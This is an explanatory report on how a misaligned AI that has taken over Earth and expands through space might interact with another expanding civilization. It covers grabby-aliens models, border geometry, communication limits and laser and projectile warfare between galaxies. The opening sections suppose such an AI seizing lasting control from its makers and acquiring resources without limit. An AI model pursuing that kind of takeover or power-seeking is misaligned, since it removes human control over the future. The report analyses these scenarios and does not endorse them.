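# What happens when an expanding misaligned AI meets another expanding civilization

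## How two expanding civilizations could come to meet

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals differ from what its makers would want and which has taken lasting control of their future. An AI that controlled the Earth could use the Sun's energy and, by astronomical standards, would soon be able to send machines to other stars, with no obvious place to stop. If another civilization is spreading in the same way from elsewhere in the universe, the two settled regions may one day meet.

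This report covers a meeting between a power that began on Earth and another civilization, biological or machine, when both are already expanding. It does not cover an expanding power reaching a planet whose inhabitants have never left it, which is a far more lopsided case. Nobody has observed two expanding civilizations meeting. The case that it could happen relies on physics for travel, on geometry and statistics for how far apart civilizations start, and on argument alone for what an AI would do.

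### Why an AI would spread

The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Metal and energy limit how many it can make, so it gains by acquiring more of both, and other solar systems have plenty. An AI whose goal involved mathematical proofs, simulated people, or the reading on some internal counter would also have reason to acquire more resources. Very different final goals favour the same means, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Even an AI with a modest-looking goal, such as keeping one vault safe forever, would have some reason to occupy the neighbouring stars, since whoever else took them might threaten the vault.

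Not every goal would lead an AI to expand. A goal could expire on a certain date, apply only to the Earth, or treat expansion itself as undesirable, and no one knows how often a failed attempt at alignment would produce a goal like that. The forum post *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* claims that a runaway AI would hoard free energy (energy still able to do work) for the rest of the universe's lifetime, but the possibility of such goals means this isn't guaranteed.

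Two expanding powers could meet even if most misaligned AIs stayed at home. If only a few in a hundred spread, those few are the ones that other civilizations would run into. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about civilizations in general. It argues that where new territory offers useful resources, selection favours whatever behaviour leads to colonizing it, and individual motives hardly matter.

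### How machines could settle galaxies

The literature usually assumes that civilizations expand using self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes after the mathematician who worked out the theory of self-replicating machines. One probe arrives in a solar system, mines it, builds more probes and sends them on. Thirty-seven doublings turn one probe into more than a hundred billion, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it at a tenth of the speed of light takes about a million years. The galaxy is some ten thousand times older than that, which leaves enough time for probes to spread across it even with long stops for mining. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) explains that the spread continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

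The main obstacle to interstellar travel is energy, according to *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026), and the energy needed rises steeply near the speed of light. A kilogram moving at half the speed of light carries about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy, and at 99 per cent it carries nearly forty times as much. But Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), concluded that a civilization spanning many stars could launch a programme to settle the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and material. Their calculation from physics removes one reason for thinking such expansion impossible, but nobody has built the machines it would require.

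Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, treats expansion to other galaxies as the natural default for a civilization that has filled its own. Such a civilization, which commands the energy and matter of a whole galaxy (type III on the Kardashev scale), has already shown that it can travel between stars, has no objection to large-scale growth and values distant resources. With self-replicating craft that take few resources to build, even the mildest preference for going further at any one of a hundred billion solar systems would be enough to start the expansion. Olson's estimates hold if roughly one in ten such civilizations expands beyond its galaxy, and he says they would need revision if only one in a thousand did.

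Because the universe is expanding, astronomers use co-moving distance, measured on a grid that stretches with space so that galaxies keep roughly fixed positions. A probe coasting across this grid slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. The frontier, the moving outer edge of a civilization's settled region, need not slow, because probes stop, refuel from local matter and launch again. Hanson and colleagues compare it to an aeroplane, whose engines hold its speed relative to the surrounding air. The expansion of space does limit how far a civilization can reach. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), Tristan Cook estimates that anything leaving Earth could still affect only about 4.5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe.

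By the time their frontiers touched, both civilizations would probably have been developing technology for many millions of years. They might therefore have reached technological maturity, the state of having nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured that any civilization will reach this state if its research doesn't stop, a hypothesis summarized in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*. If he is right, the two civilizations would have similar technology when they met, and would differ mainly in how much territory they held and where. The conjecture is an extrapolation, and not everyone accepts it. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) explores the possibility that technology runs into mundane limits at a much lower level. Such limits would also make civilizations technological equals, but they might never leave their own neighbourhoods.

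### The grabby civilizations model

The best-known model of how far apart expanding civilizations would be is that of Hanson and colleagues. In this model, a "grabby" civilization expands fast, lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it, visibly changes what it settles, and prevents new civilizations like ours from arising there. Three parameters determine the pattern of these civilizations across space and time: a power that governs how their birth rate rises over cosmic time, a constant that sets how early they appear, and the speed at which they expand.

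The estimate of the power comes from the history of life on Earth. Suppose that evolution must pass through several "hard steps", each of which would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n of them within a time T then grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. On the rare planets where all the steps succeed, they tend to be evenly spaced over the available time, so the length of a typical gap gives an estimate of their number. Earth has about 5.4 billion habitable years. Taking the 1.1 billion still to come as the gap gives about four steps so far, while taking the 0.4 billion before life appeared gives about twelve. Hanson and colleagues settle on a power of 6, with 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

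They fit the constant to today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They suppose that humanity has some chance of founding a grabby civilization within the next ten million years or so, and that it is as likely to be early as late in the order in which such civilizations appear. They estimate expansion speed from the fact that we see no such civilizations in the sky. Slow expanders would appear as patches of altered sky many times wider than the Moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so they have already taken most of the places from which they could be seen. Seeing none therefore suggests high speeds, and speeds below about a third of lightspeed fit poorly.

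On these fits, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe. They arise roughly once per million galaxies and expand at over half the speed of light, according to the model's press release, Grabby Aliens (2021). Our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. This range is wide mainly because the inputs also span wide ranges. With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated meetings falls between about 490 million and 2.2 billion years after the civilization starts. With a power of 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, it falls between about 190 and 880 million years.

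A rough check gives a similar answer. Hanson and colleagues count about 70 million galaxies in a cube 3.3 billion light-years on a side. If one civilization originates per million galaxies, the origins are some 800 million light-years apart. Two frontiers expanding toward each other, each at half the speed of light, would meet in about 800 million years, ignoring cosmic expansion and differences in starting time. A recent review, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), also places such civilizations roughly a billion light-years away, but it takes the figure from earlier work by Olson, so it is not independent evidence.

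Hanson and colleagues assume, for concreteness, that civilizations stop when they meet and keep what they have. Under that assumption, each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. But Hanson and colleagues also say that the two might fight instead, so the model offers no evidence about who keeps what.

The grabby aliens model also applies regardless of who controls a civilization. A commenter on the forum copy of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that paperclip-making AIs would probably become grabby too. Expansion could therefore still begin from Earth if such an AI took over.

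### Does our early date show that anyone is there?

Hanson and colleagues offer the model to explain why humanity appeared so early. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, and if their planets can host life, the hard-steps rule implies that most civilizations should arise long after today. They argue that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for new civilizations to arise later.

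Philosophers have objected that this argument has the same form as the Doomsday argument, in which people treat their place in the order of human births as a random draw and conclude that humanity will end soon. A universe that fills up later can at most make our early date more probable, not cause it. Judging that probability requires the viewpoint of someone who knows the cosmology but has no idea when in cosmic history they live. No one has ever been in that position, so it is hard to say how likely a grabby future should look from there. It might start out very unlikely, since it requires civilizations to be fast, lasting, visible and suppressive. The same reasoning can also be used against the hypothesis, because if grabby civilizations fill the universe, nearly all observers live later than we do and inside one of them, which makes our being early and outside evidence against it.

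Cook's conclusions in his Center on Long-Term Risk report depend heavily on which rule he uses to reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, he is almost certain that many grabby civilizations lie in our future. Under a version of the self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random pick from the observers who actually exist, he is about 85 per cent confident that there are none within reach. The second result reverses if he assumes it is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

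Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022). He argues that Cook's analysis only restates the original choice. Without a deadline, one must accept either few hard steps or short-lived habitable planets, and Cook's starting assumptions lean towards both. Hanson seems right, but his reply supports the claim that our earliness is puzzling more than it supports aliens as the explanation. A reader who accepts short-lived habitable planets can still reject that explanation, and the reply doesn't address the objection about what one could know without knowing the date.

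The existence of hard steps is disputed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been none. On their account, complex life could not appear until the Earth's surface became suitable, so geological processes set its timing. They don't claim to have falsified the older model. If they are right, the power of 6 loses its basis, but intelligent life is also less of a fluke, so neighbouring civilizations are probably no less likely.

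A survey for galaxies glowing with industrial waste heat found no obvious cases, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that this does not rule out machines that expand quietly. Hanson and colleagues concede that if expanding civilizations change their surroundings too subtly for us to have noticed, we can no longer infer their speed from the empty sky.

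The newest calculation avoids several of these disputes by assuming less. The astronomer David Kipping drops the hard steps altogether. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, supposes only that each galaxy has a small constant chance per year of launching a self-spreading wave, and asks what fraction f of galaxies such waves would have reached by now:

$$f = 1 - e^{-(X_{\text{self}} + X_{\text{wave}})}$$

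Here X_self is the expected number of launches in a given galaxy and X_wave the expected number of waves arriving from elsewhere. In a universe that did not stretch, X_wave would be

$$X_{\text{wave}} = \frac{\pi}{3}\, n\, \lambda\, u^3\, T^4$$

for n galaxies per unit volume, a launch rate λ per galaxy, a speed u and an elapsed time T. Ten times the speed therefore does the work of a thousand times as many launches. With stretching included, and launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, waves at a tenth of lightspeed would have filled half the universe by today if one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. Near lightspeed, one in a billion is enough.

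These are thresholds, and Kipping does not claim that any galaxy has crossed them. Our existence in an untouched region is weak evidence either way, because even a nearly full universe has gaps, and observers like us could only arise in them. The calculation shows how rare expanders can be and still meet, assuming their probes work.

So whether anyone is out there remains open, and the rest of the inquiry is conditional: if two expanding powers do meet, what follows?

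### What could happen at the border

Two frontiers form a border where they touch. With a fixed border, each side stops there and keeps what it reached first. With a moved border, one side has used force to take territory the other had settled. In a negotiated division, the two sides agree on who gets what. The division need not follow the line where they met, and it might even let both use the same space. War here means a fight that neither side wanted and that leaves both with less than they could have had by agreement. Absorption is the end of one side as an independent power, whether by conquest, surrender or merger. One outcome can lead to another. For example, a border might hold for a billion years and then move, and a war might end in a division or in absorption.

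## The view that whoever arrives first keeps the territory

The simplest view is that the border stays fixed where the frontiers meet. If so, the division of territory depends only on where and when each side started and how fast it travels.

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, applies this view to two civilizations a cosmological distance apart. He has in mind badly designed superintelligences as well as biological species. He assumes that both sides expand at the same constant speed, that the first to reach a galaxy owns all of it, and that the two neither share territory nor fight over it.

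The argument that both civilizations would expand at equal speeds is based on physics. Humans already have plans for probes that travel at a fifth of the speed of light, and no civilization can reach light speed. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) argues that going faster becomes so much harder between those two speeds that every ambitious civilization should end up near the same practical limit. That is plausible, but small differences could still matter over billions of years, because the faster side's frontier would gradually bend around the slower side's territory.

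A civilization also has to make refuelling stops to keep a constant speed, and these extend its reach. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light and left to coast could get about 4 billion light-years from home, or about 7.5 billion if it stopped every billion years to regain its speed.

### Why the border would be thin

Two civilizations could share a galaxy if the second arrived before the first had finished settling it. Olson thinks this would be rare, because probes would fill a galaxy faster than they could cross to the next one. In Olson (2015), *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, the probes stop at each galaxy for one thousand to ten thousand years and then coast for millions of years.

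The width of the shared zone depends on the speed v at which both sides expand and the time T it takes to fill a galaxy. One side reaches a galaxy a distance d inside its territory d/v before the frontiers meet, and the other would reach it about d/v after, a gap of about 2d/v. The second side therefore arrives before the first has filled the galaxy only if d is less than vT/2. Counting both sides of the border, the zone is vT wide. At half the speed of light, probes could cross a galaxy like ours in about 200,000 years. If T is about that long, the zone would be about 100,000 light-years wide, far less than the usual gap between large galaxies.

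However, this result depends on each side quickly using the matter it reaches. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2014) assumes in its standard scenario that 100 million years pass between the arrival of the first probes and full use of the matter there. The zone where both sides had machines would then be 50 million light-years wide and could contain many galaxies. That is still narrow compared with territories billions of light-years across, so each side's share would hardly change, but the two sides would have many more places to fight over.

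Olson also checked whether a smooth sphere is a good approximation of the region reached by probes travelling from galaxy to galaxy. He took 44,215 galaxies from a computer simulation of cosmic structure and allowed no jump longer than 60 million light-years. The shortest route to a galaxy was on average only 1.1 per cent longer than a straight line.

### The shape of the border

Suppose the two homes are a co-moving distance 2C apart, and the earlier side's frontier has travelled a co-moving distance 2A when the later side launches. From then on, both frontiers cover the same co-moving distance in any period, because the expansion of space slows them equally, so the earlier side keeps its lead of 2A.

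The frontiers meet at points that are exactly 2A further from the earlier side's home than from the later side's. A surface on which the difference between two distances is constant is one sheet of a hyperboloid. With the homes at x = −C and x = C, its equation is

$$\frac{x^2}{A^2} - \frac{y^2 + z^2}{C^2 - A^2} = 1, \qquad x > 0$$

The sheet curves around the later side's home and opens away from the earlier side. Its nearest point to the later side's home is C − A away. If both sides start at the same time, A is zero and the border is a plane halfway between their homes.

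The accelerating expansion of space limits how far each side can go. Write r₁ for the earlier side's greatest reach and r₂ for the later side's. If they are near enough to meet, Olson's formulas for their final volumes are

$$V_1 = \frac{\pi (C+A)}{3C}\left[2r_1^3 + 3r_1^2(C-A) - (C-A)(C+A)^2\right]$$

$$V_2 = \frac{\pi (C-A)}{3C}\left[2r_2^3 + 3r_2^2(C+A) - (C-A)^2(C+A)\right]$$

Light leaving today can eventually cover about 16.7 billion light-years of co-moving distance, so a frontier that starts today and expands at a fraction v of light speed can cover about 16.7v billion light-years.

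### What each side keeps

Suppose the homes are 3 billion light-years apart, so that C is 1.5 billion, and both sides start today at 0.9 of the speed of light. Each could have filled a sphere about 15 billion light-years in radius. The border cuts off the part of each sphere beyond the halfway plane, and the remaining share is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{4}\frac{C}{r} - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{C}{r}\right)^3$$

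where r is the common reach. This comes to about 57 per cent of what each would have held alone.

Now suppose that the later side launches today, just as it first sees the earlier side begin to expand. While that light crossed the distance 2C, the earlier side's frontier followed at speed v and covered 2vC, so A equals vC. At 0.9 of light speed, the frontier has crossed 2.7 of the 3 billion light-years, and the later side gets about 6 per cent of what it would have held alone. If the frontier moves at half the speed of light, the later side gets about 35 per cent.

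The table applies Olson's formulas to several speeds, with the homes still 3 billion light-years apart. Each share is what a side holds as a fraction of what it would have held with no neighbour. The unit of volume is a cube one billion light-years on a side.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Each side's share if they start together | Later side's share if it launches on sight | Later side's volume | Earlier side's share in that case |
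|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72% | 55% | 290 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 35% | 860 | 83% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 16% | 1,350 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 6% | 910 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 57% | 0.6% | 120 | 99.6% |

As the maximum speed of expansion increases, the volume the later side gets rises and then falls. At 0.99 of light speed, it gets less than half of what it gets at 0.3. Technology sets this maximum for both sides, so the later side could not gain by travelling more slowly. A higher maximum lets it go further, but also means that the earlier side's frontier follows more closely behind the light that reveals it.

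Olson puts the turning point at about three-quarters of the speed of light, and a short calculation shows why. Far from the two homes, the hyperboloid looks like a cone that opens away from the earlier side. The cone contains a fraction (1 − v)/2 of the directions in which the later side could expand, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The volume of the sphere the later side could have filled is proportional to v³, so the volume it keeps is roughly proportional to v³(1 − v), which is greatest when v is 3/4.

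The same approximation explains why distance gives so little protection, since the separation between the two civilizations does not appear in it. In Olson's full calculation, the amount left to the later side differs by only about a factor of two between a neighbour just outside our supercluster and one 8 billion light-years away, the furthest he thinks plausible.

These shares also don't depend much on how dark energy behaves, though the total volumes do. The figure of 16.7 billion light-years assumes that dark energy stays constant. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) reports signs in recent galaxy surveys that it may be weakening. In one simple model, the paper finds a 93.8 per cent probability for a form of dark energy that would eventually make the universe collapse. If frontiers could reach much further than Olson supposes, the later side's share would fall towards 5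 per cent at 0.9 of light speed and 25 per cent at half light speed. With equal starts, each side's share would fall towards a half.

Launching as soon as a neighbour becomes visible is a favourable case for the later side, because it would lose more territory by waiting. A civilization could also launch without having seen anyone. Olson calculates that the chance of at least one expanding civilization being visible to us is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The chance is about 88 per cent at half the speed of light and 27 per cent at 0.9. So faster expansion lets a neighbour take more territory and also makes us less likely to see one first. Olson's calculation depends on the self-indication assumption, which is disputed.

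### How two neighbours can trap a third

The later side can still expand to its full reach in some directions if it has one neighbour, but it may not be able to do so in any direction if it has two. Olson calls a civilization trapped if it meets a border in every direction.

Each neighbour leaves a civilization only a cone of open directions, pointing away from that neighbour, and the cone narrows as the speed limit rises. A civilization with two neighbours is trapped if their cones don't overlap, because no direction is then open to it. This happens most easily when the neighbours are on opposite sides of the sky, since their cones point in opposite directions.

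Suppose that both neighbours are 3 billion light-years away, and that the later side launches on first seeing them. If they appear 90 degrees apart in the sky, they trap it at any speed above 0.758 of the speed of light. If they are on opposite sides, Olson's formula for the critical speed reduces to

$$v_{\text{trap}} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{C + X}}$$

with X equal to 16.7 billion light-years. This gives about 0.29 of the speed of light. A trapped civilization's final volume also shrinks quickly as the speed limit rises further.

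If Hanson and colleagues are right about how common expanding civilizations are, nearly all of them end up hemmed in by others. The density of galaxies Hanson and colleagues use implies that a civilization expanding alone at half the speed of light could fill almost 5 billion galaxies. They expect even the largest territories to contain less than 1 per cent of that number. So the shares in the table apply only to a nearly empty universe, in which each civilization meets just one other.

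### What each side knows at contact

How much warning would the two sides have? The answer is easiest to derive in static space, with both sides starting at the same time and light speed set to 1. The frontiers meet halfway between the homes after a time C/v. Light from the other side's launch meets the advancing frontier earlier, after 2C/(1 + v). The frontier can therefore see the other side coming for

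$$\frac{C}{v} - \frac{2C}{1+v} = \frac{C(1-v)}{v(1+v)}$$

If two civilizations with homes 3 billion light-years apart start expanding at the same time and at half the speed of light, their frontiers meet 1 billion years after each frontier first receives light from the other's expansion. At 90% of the speed of light, the gap is about 88 million years. The expansion of space lengthens these times, by about a fifth in the slower case if both sides start today.

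This also assumes that the launch is visible at once. If expansion takes time T to visibly change a region, the warning shrinks by T/(1 + v). In Olson's 2014 scenario, T is 100 million years, which would cut the 88 million years of warning at 0.9 of light speed to about 35 million. If the visible changes took more than about 167 million years, the frontier would get no warning from them.

Those at home learn of the neighbour much later, because light from its launch takes 3 billion years to reach them. If both civilizations expand at half the speed of light, that light arrives just as the frontiers meet. If they expand at 0.9 times the speed of light, the frontiers have already been in contact for 1.3 billion years when it arrives. Any order then sent from home takes another 1.5 billion years to reach the border. Those at the frontier must therefore have brought their policy towards strangers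 with them or worked it out on the spot.

Later consultation is possible but limited. In Olson (2022), *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, accelerating expansion caps how many messages a colony and its home can ever exchange. Each message uses up part of the distance that light can still cover, as does the colonists' original journey. A colony at a distance R can take part in about

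$$n = \frac{X}{R} - \frac{1}{v}$$

one-way messages in succession, counting both directions. A colony at the first point of contact, 1.5 billion light-years from home, gets nine or ten. Beyond about 5.5 billion light-years at half the speed of light, or 7.9 billion at 0.9, a new colony can never send even one message home.

This limit could affect where the border forms. An AI that cared only about events in its home galaxy would gain nothing by settling places that could never send anything back. Olson notes that such an AI would presumably stop at the limit, which would leave the space beyond to others. A paperclip maximizer would have no such reason to stop, because it values paperclips wherever they are.

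The different parts of the border are also out of touch with one another. With equal starts, contact begins at the midpoint between the homes and spreads outward across the halfway plane as a growing disc. At a time t, the disc's radius is

$$\rho = \sqrt{v^2t^2 - C^2}$$

At first the edge of the disc moves faster than light. This breaks no physical law, because nothing travels along the edge. Separate pairs of probes are simply meeting at separate places, much as a wave that strikes a beach almost head-on breaks along its whole length nearly at once. The edge slows to light speed at a radius of

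$$\frac{Cv}{\sqrt{1-v^2}}$$

For the same two homes, that distance is about 870 million light-years at half the speed of light and 3.1 billion at 90% of it. These co-moving distances also hold in an expanding universe, because expansion reduces the co-moving speeds of light and probes in the same proportion.

Inside that radius, the probes on each stretch of border meet the other side before news of any other meeting can reach them. News of the first contact takes even longer to catch up, and reaches other stretches before their own contact only beyond 2Cv/(1 − v²), which is 2 billion light-years at half the speed of light and 14 billion at 0.9. Probes on one stretch might begin with a message and those on another with an attack, and neither group could know what the other had done. Each side would behave consistently only if all its probes carried the same instructions or reasoned in the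 same way.

### The assumption that both sides stop

The geometry shows where the frontiers would meet, but it gives neither side a reason to stop there. Olson calls the absence of sharing and fighting a default assumption, and offers his model as a starting point for work on how such civilizations would interact.

In his 2014 paper he gives one reason for ignoring reconquest. If every expanding civilization has reached the limits of technology, no far more advanced rival can arrive later and take what others have settled. But an equally advanced neighbour might still win by bringing more force to one place. Sandberg also assumes that nobody can take claimed resources, partly because a defender could destroy them before an invader profited. That argument is about whether an invader has enough reason to fight, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the border.

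Like Hanson and colleagues, others adopt similar rules for convenience. Kipping treats each galaxy's takeover as permanent because he wants to know how much of the universe has been filled, regardless of who filled it. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that borders would hold. *Once we can see them, it's too late*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, discusses whether two colliding spheres would fight, reach an agreement or merge, and notes that Hanson's argument doesn't depend on the answer. The answer matters a great deal to the other civilization, however, because it can count on its 57 or 6 per cent only if its neighbour has some reason not to cross the border.

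## The view that attack across intergalactic distances does not pay

If taking a settled galaxy would use more resources than the galaxy would provide, a neighbour that wants only resources will leave it alone. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) makes the fullest case for this in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagines two technologically mature civilizations with roughly equal resources, one occupying the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. He assumes no physics beyond what we know today. He concludes that holding a galaxy would take far fewer resources than capturing it, a condition called defence dominance. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented the argument in a 2026 video and took it to imply that each galaxy would end up belonging to whoever colonized it first.

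The evidence for this view consists of known physics and guesses about engineering. Millidge warns that he is not a physicist and may have some specifics wrong. Several of his numbers are wrong, but correcting them mostly helps the defender.

He picked two close galaxies to give the attacker its best chance. The distance between them is also roughly right for a border, because the nearest large enemy galaxy on the other side would usually be a few million light-years away, however far apart the two civilizations began.

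### Lasers

The attacker surrounds its stars with swarms of solar collectors, known as Dyson spheres, and uses their power to drive lasers aimed at one spot in the other galaxy. Millidge puts the combined power at about 10³⁵ watts, roughly 1 per cent of the Milky Way's starlight. Intergalactic space is so empty that nearly all of this light would arrive.

Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which a beam of 10³⁵ watts delivers in about two milliseconds. Millidge says ten microseconds and Wiblin says a few, but delivering the energy that fast would require at least the light output of the whole galaxy. The difference hardly matters to anyone on the planet, because the first light to arrive is the attack itself and there is no warning in either case.

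A more serious mistake concerns focus. A beam of wavelength λ that leaves an aperture of width D spreads, over a distance L, to a spot of radius

$$r = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda L}{D}$$

At a wavelength of one micron, focusing light onto a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in Andromeda takes an aperture of roughly 10¹¹ metres, about two-thirds of an astronomical unit (the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Millidge supposes that apertures thousands of kilometres across would be enough, but a 1,000-kilometre aperture gives a spot with a radius of about 0.2 astronomical units. His supposition is also inconsistent with his own figure for telescopes. He says that picking out a one-kilometre region in Andromeda takes an instrument about 100 astronomical units across, and the same diffraction limit applies to focusing a beam.

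An anonymous physics review of the essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, catches the mistake but overcorrects. It puts the aperture at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least a thousand times what its own formula gives. The review also objects that signals would take too long to cross a galaxy-wide array to keep its emitters synchronized, but the attacker doesn't need an array that large. Light crosses 10¹¹ metres in under six minutes, and arrays around different stars can aim at the same place without being synchronized.

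The sharp beam is therefore possible, but it would take a lot of resources. An array with gaps between its mirrors throws most of its light outside the central spot, so the aperture has to be nearly solid. A solid disc 10¹¹ metres wide has about 3 per cent of the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, and the attacker would need one at each of a great many stars. With 1,000-kilometre apertures instead, only about one part in 20 million of the light would land on an Earth-sized planet, and blowing the planet apart would take about 13 hours. Everything on the surface would still die almost at once, because the light would be nearly thirty billion times as bright as sunshine.

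Aiming is harder than focusing. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. To land within 300 kilometres after five million years, the attacker must know the target's velocity to about two nanometres per second. A beam 0.2 astronomical units in radius forgives an error of about a fifth of a millimetre per second, so the sharper beam may not even be the better weapon. Stars move predictably enough for a wide beam to hit the machinery around them, and planets probably do too. (Wiblin says that the Earth's path is predictable billions of years ahead. In fact planetary orbits are chaotic, and forecasts of where the Earth will be on its orbit fail after some tens of millions of years, but five million is short enough to leave it exposed.)

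A target that moves on purpose is much harder to hit. Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by one metre per second just after the light that the attacker will use to aim has left it. Five million years later, it is about 1,000 astronomical units from its predicted position. To be sure of a hit, the attacker must cover a disc of that radius, and delivering enough energy to vaporize a metre of iron everywhere in it would take the 10³⁵-watt beam about 14 hours. If the habitat changes its velocity by a kilometre per second, the time rises to about 1,600 years per habitat.

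An attacker could stop aiming and sweep its beam across the whole galaxy. The beam would pass right through, so the energy needed depends on the area of the disc seen face-on, not on the volume, which Millidge says is too vast. At 10³⁵ watts, vaporizing a metre of iron everywhere across a disc 100,000 light-years wide would take about 14 billion years. Vaporizing a centimetre would take about 140 million years, or between one and two million if the attacker used all its starlight. Empty space therefore protects habitats less than Millidge suggests, unless they also have thick walls. The defender could, however, spread out beyond the disc or rebuild behind a sweep that slow.

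### Relativistic projectiles

An attacker that wants to hit moving targets has to send something that can steer. The usual proposal is a relativistic kill vehicle, a solid object launched at a large fraction of the speed of light. At 0.9 of light speed, each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy of a 28-megaton bomb, so the vehicle needs no warhead. The attacker must supply at least that much energy per kilogram to launch it and never gets the mass back.

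Millidge imagines that the projectile would carry sensors and use them to map the defender's galaxy over the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of flight. It would then choose a target and correct its course until it hit. Near the end it might break into many small warheads.

Because it travels slower than light, the defender can see it coming. If someone at the target spots it at a distance d, the warning time is

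$$t = d\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right)$$

with d in light-years, v as a fraction of light speed and t in years. A launch seen from 2.5 million light-years away gives about 280,000 years of warning at 0.9 of light speed and about 25,000 at 0.99. A projectile first noticed 1,000 light-years away at the lower speed leaves about 110 years. At one light-hour it leaves less than seven minutes.

The defender can use this time to push the projectile slightly sideways. It does not have to destroy the projectile, because one that misses will almost certainly fly on through empty space and hit nothing. Lasers can burn off part of the surface, which pushes the projectile aside and blinds its sensors. The projectile can dodge or steer back, but only until it uses up the propellant it carries, while a laser at a star can keep firing. Wiblin treats this difference as the core of the defender's advantage.

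*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that deflecting a projectile takes more than a small push. To make a billion-kilogram projectile miss by 100 kilometres, starting one light-hour out, a defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, which the review estimates would take about 10²⁰ joules. But the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so even on that estimate, deflecting it takes a millionth of the energy that launching it did. The energy needed could be far lower, since vaporized rock gives more push per joule than light alone.

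The spreading of light hampers the attacker's beams but barely affects the defender's. At one light-hour, a mirror ten kilometres wide can focus one-micron light to a spot about 130 metres in radius. This is the strongest argument for defence in Millidge's essay, and correcting his optics makes it stronger.

### Invasion fleets

Beams and projectiles cannot occupy territory, so an attacker that wants to take it must eventually send ships that stop, and stopping takes a lot of fuel. A ship braking from half the speed of light, using a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed, must start braking with about 240 times its final mass. From 0.9 of light speed, the ratio is over two million. Wiblin describes the extra load for braking as basically the same amount again, which greatly understates it.

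A magnetic sail could slow a fleet without fuel by dragging on the thin gas between galaxies. Settlers would also have to stop, perhaps with something similar, so braking can't be impractical in general. But defenders could see an attacking fleet brake, because a rocket slowing down points its exhaust at its destination and a sail heats the gas it drags on. Millidge expects braking to last thousands of years. If a fleet slowed steadily from 0.9 of light speed over 1,000 years, the light from the start of its braking would arrive about 550 years before the fleet did.

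The ships would also be more fragile than projectiles, because they would have to carry working factories. On arrival, they would face an opponent that had already occupied every convenient source of material, and their own reinforcements would be more than 2.5 million years away.

In Millidge's scenario, the attacker therefore sends ships last. It would first map the defender's galaxy for millions of years, then strike sensors, lasers and industry with beams and projectiles timed to arrive together. It would continue the bombardment for millions more years. Small self-replicating probes would then enter through gaps in the damaged defences, use the wreckage as raw material, and build beam weapons inside the galaxy, where the delay in aiming would be thousands of years or less.

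In the opening strike, projectiles travelling at 0.9 of light speed must leave about 280,000 years before the lasers fire if both are to arrive at the same time. Anyone who sees the projectiles leave will know that something is coming, so the beams will not be a surprise. The attacker would also have to wait five million years after firing to see what its first beams had done.

### How a defender would arrange its galaxy

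The first precaution Millidge's defender takes is to avoid living near anything that moves predictably. It extracts the hydrogen from its stars and divides it among billions of habitats, each of which has fuel for billions of years and changes its orbit at random every few thousand years. Millidge compares attacking such a civilization to trying "to punch holes in a fog". The defender treats anything that must stay near a star or the central black hole as expendable.

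Scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, as the review objects, and Millidge himself says that such a galaxy would glow evenly with it. But his defence doesn't require hiding the heat, because it depends on the attacker not knowing where each habitat will be in 2.5 million years. The review is right to criticise his separate suggestion that habitats could shelter behind a black hole, because the hole bends passing light inward and makes the beam brighter a short way behind it.

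The defender would spread telescopes, radar and sentinel probes around the galaxy, perhaps out to millions of light-years, and lay dust clouds across the likely approaches to damage projectiles and make them glow. Lasers with overlapping fields of fire would cover the interior. A first strike would target these systems, so the defender would keep cold, silent spares on obscure orbits.

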